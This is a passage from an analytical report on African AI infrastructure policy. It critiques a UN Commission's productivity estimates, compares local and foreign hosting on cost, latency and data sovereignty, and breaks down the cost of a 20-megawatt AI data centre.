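In November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed another fund. Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, reported that this Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund would have $10 billion and anchor a wider $50 billion. Adding the three plans' sums together would be a mistake, because the plans would probably approach many of the same development banks, governments and private investors, and a dollar raised by one might also count towards another's target.

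### The Nairobi summit and the missed boom

France and Kenya hosted the Africa Forward summit in Nairobi on 11 and 12 May 2026 (AFD, *Africa Forward*, 2026). AI was the main topic, according to Ndege's *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026). A few years earlier, African AI policy had been about ethics, digital literacy and help for start-ups, but governments were now discussing cloud infrastructure, regional computing capacity and models in local languages.

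*Macron Bets on Kenya in a €23 Billion Pivot to Anglophone Africa* (Ncube, 2026) described the summit's headline sum of €23 billion ($27 billion) as French investment pledges. The sum covers many sectors, and the deals at the summit included €700 million for the port of Mombasa, so it is a poor guide to how much will go to computing.

Work on AI itself involves smaller sums, as a French-Kenyan programme for AI researchers illustrates. *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in July the two governments promoted a plan for AI clusters in six countries, with €1.9 million for African language models. At the association's average cost, that would pay for about a fifth of a megawatt of ordinary data-centre capacity. It could achieve a good deal more if spent on fine-tuning existing models.

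By November 2026, seven months after Tangier, the African Development Bank had found that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the worldwide surge of investment in AI and computing, according to *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026). *Intelligence artificielle* (Camara, 2026) described the bank's report as showing that Africa remained on the margins while technology investment and AI drove more of the world's growth. Mzekandaba cited UN figures showing that in 2025 data centres made up over a fifth of all greenfield foreign direct investment, which is money that companies spend on building new operations abroad.

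## What economic gain does the Commission expect from the investment?

The Commission expects frontier technologies to raise productivity, which has added almost nothing to Africa's growth since 2000. Its main estimate is that a 1% rise in technological readiness could yield about 2.26 percentage points of productivity growth. This estimate looks far too high and covers much more than AI. The papers the Commission gave ministers contain no estimate of the return on data centres.

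### Growth without productivity

African economies have grown mainly by adding workers and capital (machines, buildings and equipment), so the Commission sees room to get more out of both. Frontier technologies could do that, but they need data centres, electricity and networks, so building these should speed up growth.

The claim about past growth comes from growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources. The usual equation is:

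growth in output = growth in TFP + (α × growth in capital) + ((1 − α) × growth in labour)

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. TFP, or total factor productivity, is how much an economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour. Economists can't measure it directly, so they calculate the other terms and treat the remainder as TFP growth.

Suppose α is 0.4, capital grows by 5% a year and labour by 2.5%. Capital then accounts for 2 points of growth and labour for 1.5. If output grows by 3.5%, nothing is left over, so TFP has not grown. If output grows by 4.5%, TFP accounts for the extra point. Because TFP is a remainder, it also reflects factors that have little to do with technology. For example, a drought or an error in the statistics can lower it.

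In its issues paper, the Commission put Africa's average growth at 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2023 and found no significant contribution from total factor productivity (TFP), though in the executive summary it called the contribution negative. The ministers' figure of 4.2% covers 2000 to 2024. Africa would have had to grow by about 21% in 2024 for the extra year to explain the gap, so the averages must come from different data or methods. If capital and labour contributed 3.5 points a year and output grew by 4.2%, TFP added 0.7 points, which is low but not zero. In their final statement, the ministers called TFP's contribution "still limited".

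Most other research has similar findings. The International Monetary Fund found in April 2026 that output per worker in sub-Saharan Africa was essentially the same in 2024 as in 1991, according to Finance in Africa's *New report exposes sub-Saharan Africa's three decade productivity stagnation*. It also found that TFP had added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth over 25 years. The World Bank's *Boosting Productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa* also describes the contribution of TFP growth as negligible.

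By contrast, *Analyzing Africa's Total Factor Productivity Trends* (2018) found that TFP in 42 African countries rose by 1.97% a year between 1992 and 2007. It used a different method, comparing each country with the best performers in the group instead of calculating TFP as a remainder. Its period also ends in 2007, so it misses most of the years the Commission studied. The Commission's premise is probably right in substance, even if the exact figure is uncertain.

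The World Bank's *Africa Economic Update* (2026), published in April, lists low investment as a problem alongside weak productivity. A region can have too little capital even when capital accounts for much of its growth. Data centres are themselves capital, so building one adds to output through the capital term of the equation, as building a hotel would. The data centre raises TFP only if banks, factories and public offices use it to get more from the workers and equipment they already have.

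Stephen Karingi said when he presented the 2026 report that even a small rise in productivity would be worth having, according to African Business' *Frontier technologies offer Africa a way out of low productivity* (2026). An economy that grows by 4.5% a year instead of 3.5% is about 10% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

### The 2.26 estimate

According to the official record, Karingi also presented the central estimate, which is that a 1% rise in an index of readiness for frontier technologies could add about 2.26 points to productivity growth, with the gain taking three to four years to appear. The record, the executive summary and the issues paper all omit the statistical model, the data, the countries and the other influences that the researchers took into account, so nobody could repeat the calculation from these texts.

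The index comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. According to the Commission's concept note, it has five components: use of information and communications technology, research and development investment, the population's skills, access to finance, and industrial activity. A country can therefore raise its score by expanding bank lending or opening factories, without adopting any AI. Data centres are not a separate component, so a minister could not work out what a data centre adds even from a perfect estimate of the index's effect.

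It is also unclear whether the estimate shows cause or only association. Countries that are already becoming more productive can afford more research and better schools, which raises their readiness scores. Peace or good government could raise both readiness and productivity. A delay of three to four years between readiness and productivity makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because companies invest in technology when they expect good years ahead. In the issues paper, the Commission wrote cautiously that productivity and growth dividends "are associated with technology adoption", but the "could yield" in the record of the launch is easier to read as a promise.

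The size of the figure is another reason for doubt. If the effect grew in proportion, a 5% rise in the index would yield 11.3 points of productivity growth. If all of that came in a single year, on top of 3.5% growth, the total would be 14.8%. Spread evenly over four years, it would add about 2.8 points a year and bring growth to 6.3%. The second result is possible, but it would be a remarkably large gain from a modest improvement in the index, and a 10% rise would imply double the gain. Estimates of this kind usually hold only for small changes.

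The gain also depends on whether productivity rises once or keeps growing faster. A single 2.26% rise would add about $77 billion to output each year, based on the Commission's figure of $3.4 trillion for the continent's GDP. If productivity growth stayed 2.26 points higher for ten years, the economy would end up 25% larger than it otherwise would have been. The record supports either reading, though the executive summary describes effects "compounding over time", which is closer to the second.

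The estimate that a 1% rise in readiness adds 2.26 points of productivity growth is hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding that productivity has barely grown since 2000. Hanan Morsy told the ministers that access to digital and frontier technologies was already expanding, so some of the gain should have appeared by now. Perhaps African readiness scores barely rose, or other problems cancelled out the gains, but the simplest explanation is that the estimate is too high.

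The Commission's second estimate is much smaller. In the concept note, it calculated that a one-unit rise on the same index could generate $8.1 billion in TFP after five years and $27.5 billion in GDP. UNCTAD publishes scores between 0 and 1, so one unit would span the whole scale. The Commission probably converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. On that scale, a 1% rise for a country scoring 25 is a quarter of a point. Across the continent, a rise of that size would be worth about $7 billion in GDP by the concept note's estimate, compared with $77 billion by the one Karingi presented. If "1 per cent" loosely meant one point out of 100, Karingi's figure is about three times the concept note's.

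The second estimate, $27.5 billion, is more believable because it equals about 0.8% of Africa's GDP. But less than a third of it comes from TFP. The Commission attributed the rest to better use of labour and capital, including more people joining the workforce. Some of the gain therefore comes from adding workers, the kind of growth the Commission wants Africa to move beyond.

Neither estimate includes the cost of achieving the gain. To calculate a return, a finance minister would need to know how much it costs to raise the index by 1%, and how much of that rise a data centre would provide. The government would also receive only part of any gain. The Commission puts average tax revenue in Africa at less than 15.8% of GDP, so $27.5 billion of extra output would bring in at most about $4.3 billion in tax across the continent.

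### The other numbers

Several larger figures appear in the same papers. They are easy to mistake for forecasts of what Africa would gain.

The Commission wrote in the issues paper that AI would contribute 5.6% to the GDP of "Africa, Oceania and developing Asian markets" by 2030. The accounting firm PwC published that estimate in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The 5.6% is an average for the whole group, so Africa's own figure could be much lower. For example, if Africa made up a third of the group's economy and gained 3% while the rest gained 6.9%, the average would still be 5.6%. The Commission compared the 5.6% with PwC's estimate of 14.5% for North America to show that Africa was behind.

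The $16.4 trillion figure in the issues paper and the ministerial statement is UNCTAD's projection of the world market for frontier technologies in 2033, up from $2.5 trillion in 2023. According to Serrari Group's *From Factor Growth to Innovation Engine*, AI accounts for $4.8 trillion of the 2033 total. These figures are sales, most of which will take place outside Africa. The Commission expects Africa to have about 0.9% of the world market for the Internet of things in 2031. The same share of the 2033 AI market would be about $43 billion.

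Even that amount would be what Africans spend on AI, not what they earn from it. If a bank in Lagos pays a foreign company for AI software, the African market grows and so does Nigeria's import bill. The country gains if the software saves the bank more than it costs.

Newer estimates are more modest. In a 2025 paper, the Commission cited an estimate that generative AI, which produces text and images, could add $61 billion to $103 billion in productivity in Africa, or about 2% to 3% of the continent's GDP, if organisations used it at scale. *World Bank raises Africa's 2026 growth forecast, urges AI investments* (2026) reported in October that the bank had raised its growth forecast from 4.1% to 4.3% and urged governments to embrace AI. The bank attributed the higher forecast to stronger performance across the region.

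The Commission also estimated in the issues paper that raising research spending to 1% of GDP and creating national innovation funds could generate $60 billion to $70 billion a year. It gave no source for this figure. One per cent of GDP is about $34 billion, so the claimed return is roughly $2 for each dollar of total research spending. The Commission gave no comparable figure for data centres.

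The tax examples in the concept note are more concrete. The Commission credits AI and related tools with helping South Africa's tax authority collect an additional 293.7 billion rand in 2022/23, about $17 billion at the exchange rate of late 2025. In Kenya, a similar system helped recover 62 billion shillings, or about $480 million. These sums are mostly transfers from taxpayers to the state and add little to GDP directly. The Commission doesn't say how much ordinary audits would have collected, and it doesn't mention a new data centre in either case.

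The jobs figures have the same problem as the market figures. The ministers noted that AI and automation could create a net 78 million jobs by 2030, but that is a world total: 170 million new jobs minus 92 million lost. The Commission warned that the losses tend to come first, and that the new jobs are often in other places and need other skills.

### The ability to use it

Morsy told the ministers that the main obstacle to growth was a limited ability to absorb technology, rather than a lack of access to it. Absorbing technology means adapting it to local needs and spreading it widely enough to raise productivity. This is an important caveat for any plan that starts with buying equipment. In the executive summary, the Commission advised governments to shift their emphasis from "digital expansion" alone to skills and productive capabilities. It found that skills and industrial upgrading consistently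 raised productivity and output, while information and communications technology gave only a short-term boost.

The effects also vary by sector. The shares of GDP below come from the Commission's *Overview of recent economic and social developments in Africa* (2025), and the findings come from the executive summary.

| Sector | Share of GDP in 2024 | Gains from frontier technologies | What would help |
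|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 49.0% | Rapid and significant, especially in telecoms, finance, logistics and online sales | More skilled workers |
| Agriculture | 17.9% | Limited, with short-term costs in some places | Irrigation, machinery, research, finance and digital access |
| Manufacturing | 11.3% | The most consistent | Industrial clusters, automation and better logistics |

Manufacturing has the most reliable gains of the three sectors, but it is also the smallest. The concept note reports that sensors, data analysis and predictive maintenance, which detects faults before a machine breaks down, raised productivity by 15% to 25% in manufacturing and resource industries. If every African manufacturer achieved that, GDP would rise by about 1.7% to 2.8%. Services could matter more because they make up almost half of the economy, but the Commission found that Africa has too few skilled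 people to sustain the sector's growth.

Agriculture employs more people than any other sector, so weak results there limit how widely the benefits spread. Gatete has written that farmers need irrigation, rural broadband and data platforms before they can gain much. Some of the Commission's best farming examples need very little computing and no AI data centre. Solar-powered drip irrigation with sensors halved water and energy costs for small farmers in Kenya. A drought-tolerant maize variety yielded 35% to 50% more than conventional maize in dry conditions.

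The skills problem begins in primary school. According to the executive summary, only an estimated 13% of African children can read and understand a simple story by age 10. Enrolment in higher education is 9%, compared with 42% worldwide. In a 2019 comparison, half of African countries taught computing in schools, against 85% of countries elsewhere.

The cost of getting online is another limit. Karingi said that high mobile data prices effectively shut many young people out of the digital economy. At the round table on data centres, Angela Wamola of GSMA, the mobile operators' association, said that phones were becoming more expensive as manufacturers turned to equipment for AI servers and data centres. Africa buys more than half of the world's low-end devices, so the AI boom may be making it harder for Africans to get online.

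Older research also suggests that countries do not catch up automatically. *Determinants of technology catch-up in MENA and SSA countries* (Serranito, 2017) studied African and Middle Eastern economies from 1970 to 2010 and found that a country's ability to adopt foreign technology depended on its people's education and the development of its financial markets. Openness was the only factor with a robust positive effect on productivity growth. The study predates modern AI, but a company still needs trained staff and money to use a new tool.

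All this is an argument against building data centres first and hoping that users follow. The usual reply is that skills and computing complement each other. Programmers with no machines to work on may emigrate, and a university can't teach students to train models without chips. Waiting until every child can read would take decades, while banks and telecoms companies could use AI now.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't mean that governments should spend equally on both. Suppose a country's benefit equals its computing capacity multiplied by its skills, and it has 8 units of computing but only 2 of skills, for a benefit of 16. One more unit of computing raises the benefit to 18, while one more unit of skills raises it to 24. When two inputs complement each other, adding a unit of the scarcer one usually helps more. The half-fitted data centres outside South Africa suggest that ordinary server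 space is not the scarce input there, though AI chips may be.

The Commission took a similar view a month after Tangier in *Issues and challenges regarding sustainable economic transformation in Africa* (2026). For labour-intensive sectors with low productivity, it recommended building basic capacities "either before or in parallel with" new technology. Sectors that rely more on capital and knowledge could adopt new technology sooner if they already had industrial capacity and skilled workers. On this advice, a country with established banks and software companies has a better case for AI computing than one where most people farm and few are online. Even the first country would have to show that its companies need the computers nearby, since they could get many of these gains by renting machines abroad.

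Few experts doubt that infrastructure helps growth, but they disagree on how much, according to the World Bank's book on African productivity. The ministers' conference in Tangier encouraged governments to measure how digital technologies affect growth and asked the Commission to help them, including with measuring the effects of AI.

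## Why host the computers in Africa instead of renting them abroad?

Governments have good reason to keep some records and services on computers in their own countries, mainly to retain legal control and to keep services running when international connections fail. Cost is a weak reason to host locally, and shorter delays are a strong reason for only a few uses. Hosting data in Africa also doesn't guarantee a government control of it, because a foreign company may run the servers and have to obey a foreign court.

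In its issues paper, the Commission warned that relying on data centres outside Africa can raise costs, lengthen delays, and put sensitive data at greater risk of exposure. It gave no figures for any of these claims. The draft ministerial statement omitted "can" and presented all three as facts.

### Cost

Renting computers abroad can be more expensive because someone has to pay to send the data through undersea cables, and because foreign cloud companies usually bill in dollars or euros. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, made the point about cables in the university's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots*, arguing that local data centres would make digital services cheaper for everyone, but he gave no prices.

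The cost of sending data is trivial for most uses of a chatbot, since a typed question and its answer take up a few kilobytes. It matters more for video or hospital scans, which can be many thousands of times larger. A local data centre is one way to reduce that cost, and more undersea cable capacity is another. Aimuengheuwa cited an International Finance Corporation estimate that doubling this capacity could cut bandwidth prices by 30% to 50%.

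Currency is a better argument for hosting locally. Launch Base Africa's *It's no longer about the rack space* (2025) described Nigerian cloud companies, including Nobus and Layer3, that attract customers by billing in naira. When the naira falls, these customers avoid the immediate increase they would face if they were billed in dollars. But the cloud companies have to buy their servers abroad, so they can delay price increases more easily than they can avoid them.

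*Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile operators' association GSMA, finds that computing generally costs about the same in absolute terms across regions, but is expensive in Africa because incomes are low. The price of a GPU equals 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Hosting the GPU in Africa doesn't change that, and may add to the cost, because countries such as Ethiopia charge high import taxes on hardware. A customer renting a machine in Frankfurt avoids those taxes. But foreign-exchange restrictions limit Ethiopian customers' access to foreign cloud services, whatever the price.

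Local machines also have to stay busy to keep the cost per hour down. If an AI server costs $100,000 a year to own and run, each hour of use costs about $14 when customers use it 80% of the time and $57 when they use it 20% of the time. A large foreign cloud company can keep its machines busier than an African operator with half-empty data centres because it draws customers from many countries. The Commission's claim about cost probably holds for organisations that move huge files or can't get dollars, but nobody at Tangier showed that it holds for most users.

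### Delay

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Johannesburg is roughly 9,000 kilometres from Amsterdam, so a message and its reply need at least 90 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables don't follow the shortest route. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* reports a median round-trip time of 164 milliseconds between its data centres in Johannesburg and the Netherlands in June 2025, and 219 milliseconds from Johannesburg to the eastern United States.

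Ajao's *African Last-Mile Latency* shows, using measurements from 2026, that Johannesburg is an extreme case. The measurements come from AFRICLOUD, a hosting company with sites in Lisbon and Johannesburg. They reflect the best route found to each place, so ordinary users will often wait longer.

| User's location | Round trip to Lisbon | Round trip to Johannesburg |
|---|---|---|
| Casablanca, Morocco | 11 ms | 196 ms |
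| Lagos, Nigeria | 70 ms | Not given |
| Nairobi, Kenya | Not given | 51 ms |
| Chad | 126 ms | 354 ms |
| Cameroon | 179 ms | 198 ms |

A user in Morocco can reach a server in Portugal much faster than one in South Africa. Whether a service is hosted in Africa is therefore a poor guide to its speed, and the continent could meet a target for data centres without helping Cameroon at all. Dang and Mohan (2021) had already found that users in large parts of Africa could get faster connections to a better-equipped continent overseas than to other parts of their own.

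Part of the delay in reaching cloud services from Africa comes from routing. *Measuring Cloud Latency in Africa* reports a month of tests that Babasanmi and Chavula ran in 2021 from 69 points across the continent. The median delay to the big cloud companies' South African sites was 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 31 to 34 for European users reaching Ireland. Some traffic from Botswana to Cape Town, in neighbouring South Africa, went through the United Kingdom. Such detours often happen because networks have no direct connection with each other, and a new data centre doesn't create one.

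Better connections can greatly reduce delays without large data centres. The satellite internet service Starlink moved most of its African users to ground connections in Lagos, Nairobi or Johannesburg in early 2025. Delays then roughly halved in most of the African countries studied, according to *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025). That study measured access to stored web content, which a company can copy to a small server near the user. An AI model has to compute a fresh answer each time. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) points out that storing content locally therefore can't remove the trip to a distant model.

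How much of this delay a user notices depends on the task. A chatbot may take ten seconds to write a long answer, and hosting it nearby might save a tenth of a second at the start. In a spoken conversation, the same saving comes at every turn, and people notice even short pauses. The delay also adds up when a program must wait for one reply before sending its next request. Twenty such exchanges take 3.3 seconds at 164 milliseconds each, but 0.8 seconds at 40 milliseconds, about the median Aimuengheuwa reported where a local cloud site exists. Fraud checks on payments and control of factory machines can work this way.

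An African data centre with too few chips could respond more slowly than a distant one with chips to spare, because requests would have to queue. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) measured how long a small version of Anthropic's Claude took to begin its answer at Amazon data centres around the world, using over 900,000 measurements from August 2025 and January 2026. The nearest site was usually fastest. But at three busy sites in Britain and the United States, the slowest 5% of local requests took longer than the slowest 5% sent to another continent. Network delay stayed steady, so Martin and Dogar attributed the difference to queues for GPUs, though they couldn't see inside Amazon's system to confirm it.

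### Exposure

Most African data is stored abroad, mainly in Europe and North America. The Commission worries most about medical, financial and security records. Criminals may steal the data, a foreign state may demand it, or a supplier may cut off access to it.

Moving data home may not protect it from thieves. The Commission noted in the issues paper that many African countries have no national cybersecurity strategy or team to respond to attacks. More than 40 African countries have data protection laws, but Aimuengheuwa reported that their capacity to enforce them usually lags behind. A ministry that moved its records from a well-defended foreign site to a poorly defended local one would reduce its legal risk but increase the risk of theft.

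The best-known legal risk is the US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. It lets American authorities with a warrant or another legal order compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A company can ask a US court to cancel an order that would break another country's law, but the Act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have a suitable agreement with the United States.

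An American cloud company therefore has the same duty under the Act wherever it stores the data. In its concept note on data centres, the Commission wrote that "sovereign cloud" systems protect people's identities and financial records from foreign legal claims. That is true only if the foreign court has no jurisdiction over the company running the system, and American courts may have jurisdiction over an African company that does a lot of business in the United States.

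Encryption offers partial protection. If a hospital scrambles its files and keeps the only key, the cloud company cannot hand over anything readable. This works well for storage and backups but less well for AI, because a model normally can't analyse records until they are unscrambled.

A foreign provider could also cut off access, a real danger but one that is harder to measure. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Microsoft's decision to end an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. *Fear of foreign shutdowns drives local cloud demand* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 has made businesses in South Africa think harder about such risks. Garron Brewitt of Altron, a technology company that sells local hosting, told Mawson that demand for it had "definitely" risen. Altron is well placed to observe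 this demand, but it also has a commercial interest in it.

Accidents, like politics, can cut off access to computers abroad. In March 2024, damage to undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted internet service in about a dozen African countries. Marwala lists cable cuts among the reasons for local data centres, and this may be a better argument than any of the Commission's three. A clinic whose records are stored in the same country can keep working during a cable cut, as long as the login system and everything else it needs are there too.

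### Four meanings of sovereignty

Data sovereignty is a country's legal and practical control over data about its people and institutions. At Tangier the phrase was "sovereign data", which allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) described as data stored, processed and governed within the continent. This description combines several questions a minister could be asking: where the data is stored, whose law applies to it, who owns the building, and who supplies the chips and models.

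Suppose a South African hospital group keeps its patient records in Microsoft's data centre in Johannesburg and summarises them there with an American AI model running on American chips. South African law applies to the records, but US authorities can also demand them from Microsoft, which owns the site. The group has gained a faster connection and local storage, but very little independence. A Kenyan hospital using the same site would also be storing its records outside its own country.

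| Arrangement | Data in the country | Out of reach of US orders | Building locally owned | Chips and model locally made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company's site in Europe | No | No | No | No |
| American cloud company's site at home | Yes | No | No | No |
| American cloud company's servers in a local firm's building | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| State-run servers with a downloaded model | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, but nobody can withdraw the model |

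Who owns the building matters less than who runs the servers. A foreign landlord that only supplies space, power and cooling usually can't read its tenants' data, so an order to hand over that data would yield little. But the landlord could still cut the power or end the lease.

A government can have data centres on its territory and still have little control over them, as Europe shows. Europe has many data centres, but *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers who say that European governments and companies rarely manage to switch even from one American cloud supplier to another. The paper distinguishes an older idea of sovereignty, based on territory, from a newer one based on control. In *Sovereign cloud needs proof*, Madiba (2026) turns the newer idea into questions a South African customer can ask a supplier: who holds the encryption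 keys, who administers the service, where the system that controls it is located, and whether the customer can leave on its own terms.

### Who may have the chips

Almost all advanced AI chips on the open market are American designs, mostly from Nvidia, and US export rules can apply to them even when they are made in Taiwan. A state that owns its data centre therefore still needs the US government to approve, or at least not block, its purchase of these chips. The rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the US government published limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including nearly all of Africa, could buy, then withdrew them in May before companies had to comply.

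A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them.

The change in American chip policy should have little effect on a data centre in Nairobi that serves Kenyan banks and hospitals. But a new site often depends on one large customer to fill it. If that customer were a Chinese AI company, the operator would now have to find out whether its chips need a licence before counting on the income. American policy also affects computers rented abroad, since they need the same chips, but the foreign operator bears the risk of being left with an unusable building.

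The Commission warns in its issues paper that imported hardware, software and cloud services expose African economies to shortages, price swings and dependence on a single supplier. Building more data centres in Africa would make these economies less dependent on foreign cloud services, but more reliant on imported hardware.

### Renting, downloading and sharing

There is a strong case for renting computers abroad. A start-up can rent a powerful machine for an afternoon and pay only for that time. It doesn't have to buy the chip, secure electricity or replace the machine when a better one comes out. Renting abroad may also give it access to better models. When Martin and Dogar mapped Amazon's AI service, it ran in 30 regions, but only three offered Claude Opus 4.1, a more capable model at the time. A company may therefore have to send its hardest questions abroad even if Amazon has a data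 centre nearby.

Downloadable models offer independence at a much lower price than a data centre. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy without sending data anywhere. *Llama 3.1 8B*, for example, has 8 billion of these numbers, making it small by current standards. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes an experiment that split this model between two PCs linked by ordinary Wi-Fi. Answers began after 122 to 786 milliseconds, depending on the length of the question. Each exchange over the Wi-Fi took about 6 milliseconds, a tenth of the time needed to produce each word fragment. That implies about 16 fragments a second, faster than most people read.

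A tax office could use a system like this to sort letters or search its own manuals, and it would keep working even if every undersea cable failed. Phones can also do some jobs on their own. GSMA describes the Kenyan company Fastagger, which makes AI models for cheap phones with poor connections, and phones already help farmers identify crop diseases. But small models make more mistakes, the largest downloadable ones need a server full of AI chips, and two PCs can't serve a whole country. A government could still use machines like these to test what its staff need before it commissions anything larger.

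Shared regional centres, which the Commission and the ministers both favour, suit work that is too big for one country's budget. Several countries sharing one site can keep its chips busy for more of the day. Southern Africa looks the most promising on speed, because Ajao's best routes from Johannesburg take under 20 milliseconds to Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. Morocco would do better to share with Portugal.

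Sharing data centres, however, brings back the legal problem of storing data abroad. If Zambia keeps its tax records in Johannesburg, South African courts may have jurisdiction over them. The ministers' draft statement ties joint data centres to common regulation and "trusted data governance frameworks". The countries would need to agree on these before any of them handed over sensitive files.

Data embassies are one way to solve this. A state places its servers in another country, and the host agrees by treaty that the servers remain under the owner's control, much like an embassy building. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to store copies of its most important records in case something happened at home. Speakers at Tangier recommended the model as a way to pool demand and resources, according to UNECA's *African leaders champion sovereign data to strengthen economic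 security and continental integration* (2026).

For a country with no good data centre of its own, storing its population register in another African country under a treaty could be the quickest way to protect it from flood or war. This depends on the host keeping its word and on the cables staying intact, so it works better as a backup than as the only copy. The treaty wouldn't bind an American court, so an American company would be a poor choice to run the servers.

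### Digital colonialism and the cost of closed borders

Besides the legal risks, some critics object to what they call "digital colonialism", in which foreign companies take data from African users, turn it into products and keep most of the profit. The Commission repeats the charge in its issues paper, saying that large foreign technology companies profit from Africans' data without adequate regulation. It also observes that outsiders pay for much of Africa's digital infrastructure, which raises worries about control and surveillance. Those worries are in tension with its call to attract more private investment, much of which would come from abroad.

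South Africa's experience suggests that building more data centres won't satisfy these critics. The country already has what its deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, called the largest data-centre campus on the continent. He still complained in November 2026 that much of the value of African users' data flows out of Africa, and said that "adoption is not the same as ownership" (Tredger, 2026, *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty*). A foreign company can store all its data in Johannesburg and still send the profits home. Tax, competition law and African ownership of companies bear more directly on that complaint than the location of servers does.

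Whitehead (2026), in *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa*, notes that the debate has often centred on where data is stored, how it crosses borders and who has authority over it. The objection to forbidding data from leaving a country is that this raises costs. Suppose a payments company serves ten countries from one main site and one backup. If each country requires its own main site and backup, the company needs 20 sites. It may pass the cost on to customers or leave the smaller countries. Local customers also lose access to cheaper foreign suppliers, so local suppliers face less pressure to keep prices down.

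Supporters of local storage rules argue that the rules create the steady demand local data centres need. They may, but customers then pay for the industry through higher prices, a cost that appears in no budget. The Commission and the ministers stopped short of a general ban on sending data abroad. Both want laws that balance the flow of data across borders against security and privacy, and common rules that would make Africa a single digital market. A separate storage requirement in each of 54 countries would work against that market.

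### What needs to stay at home

At Tangier, Mozambique's communications minister, Américo Muchanga, proposed a more selective approach in which each country would classify its data and decide which of it belongs on government premises or in a sovereign cloud. Countries would then need to host much less at home than the term "AI infrastructure" suggests.

The case for local hosting, on servers that a foreign company doesn't control, is strongest for security files, tax records, population registers and identifiable health records. The reasons are law and continuity of service. Speed matters less, since a delay of a fifth of a second makes little difference when handling a tax return. Most of this is ordinary storage and database work that needs few AI chips. If officials want to use AI to read the records, a downloaded model running on a modest server may be enough.

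Payment checks, voice services and machine control need nearby computers to respond quickly, but those computers can be across a border if the cables are good. A foreign-owned site may work well when the data isn't sensitive. A public chatbot about farming or school timetables can run almost anywhere.

Training large models from scratch is the weakest reason to host the computers in Africa, because developers can do it wherever chips and power are plentiful and bring the finished model home. The exception is training on data that must not leave the country, such as medical scans, but even then it usually makes more sense to fine-tune an existing model on a local machine than to build a new one. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, also wanted AI that Africans can audit. Auditing a model and adapting it to African languages both require local data, skilled people and access to the model's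 workings, but only a small part of that work needs a large data centre at home.

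## What does an AI data centre cost, and can it repay a loan?

An AI data centre costs about $50 million per megawatt, and about 70% of that pays for chips and servers that may earn good revenue for only about five years. At the rental prices of November 2026, an owner who borrowed the full cost of a 20-megawatt site at 10% interest could repay the loan by selling about 60% of the site's computing time on long contracts. That is achievable in a busy market, but African data centres can be as little as 40% full, and a fall in rental prices or in the local currency would soon make the site lose money.

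### What the money buys

The best-known cost estimate for Africa leaves out the servers and their chips. Jayaram and colleagues expect the continent to need $10 billion to $20 billion by 2030, which would pay for another 1.1 to 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at roughly $9 million to $11 million per megawatt. They note in a footnote that the sum covers "the shell only" and excludes fitting out. They don't define the shell, but the figure is too high for land and walls alone, so it probably includes much of the power and cooling equipment. The World Economic Forum describes the same sum as construction spending, which also excludes servers.

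A building for AI chips costs more than an ordinary one. IB Interview Questions, a training site for bankers, cites cost figures from two property consultancies that exclude the chips. Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 average for the newest sites in the United States and Canada was $17.6 million per megawatt, while CBRE's range for the most demanding buildings was $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. A fair working assumption is $15 million per megawatt. African projects may cost more because few of the parts are available locally, and importing them adds delays and fees.

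The chips cost more than twice as much as the rest of the data centre. According to recent purchase orders cited in Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), small buyers paid just under $5.0 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about $5.7 million including installation and connections. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of these chips. At that rate, a 20-megawatt site would hold about 9,600 chips in 133 racks, costing $665 million to $760 million, or $33 million to $38 million per megawatt.

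The largest cloud companies pay less, about $4 million for the same rack and $7.8 million for one with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. The newer racks also draw more power, so the cost per megawatt rises much less than the price of a rack. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles such machines, that works out at about $32 million per megawatt for the racks and $15 million for the rest of the data centre.

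The table applies these figures to a site with 20 megawatts for its computers, the top of the range Adil El Youssefi gave for a small AI factory at Tangier. It allots $35 million per megawatt to chips and servers, and divides the other $15 million by the shares in IB Interview Questions.

| Part of the site | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Land and building | $50 million |
| Cooling | $50 million |
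| Transformers, switchgear, backup power and generators | $135 million |
| Fitting out, fees and a reserve for overruns | $65 million |
| Chips and servers | $700 million |
| **Total** | **$1 billion** |

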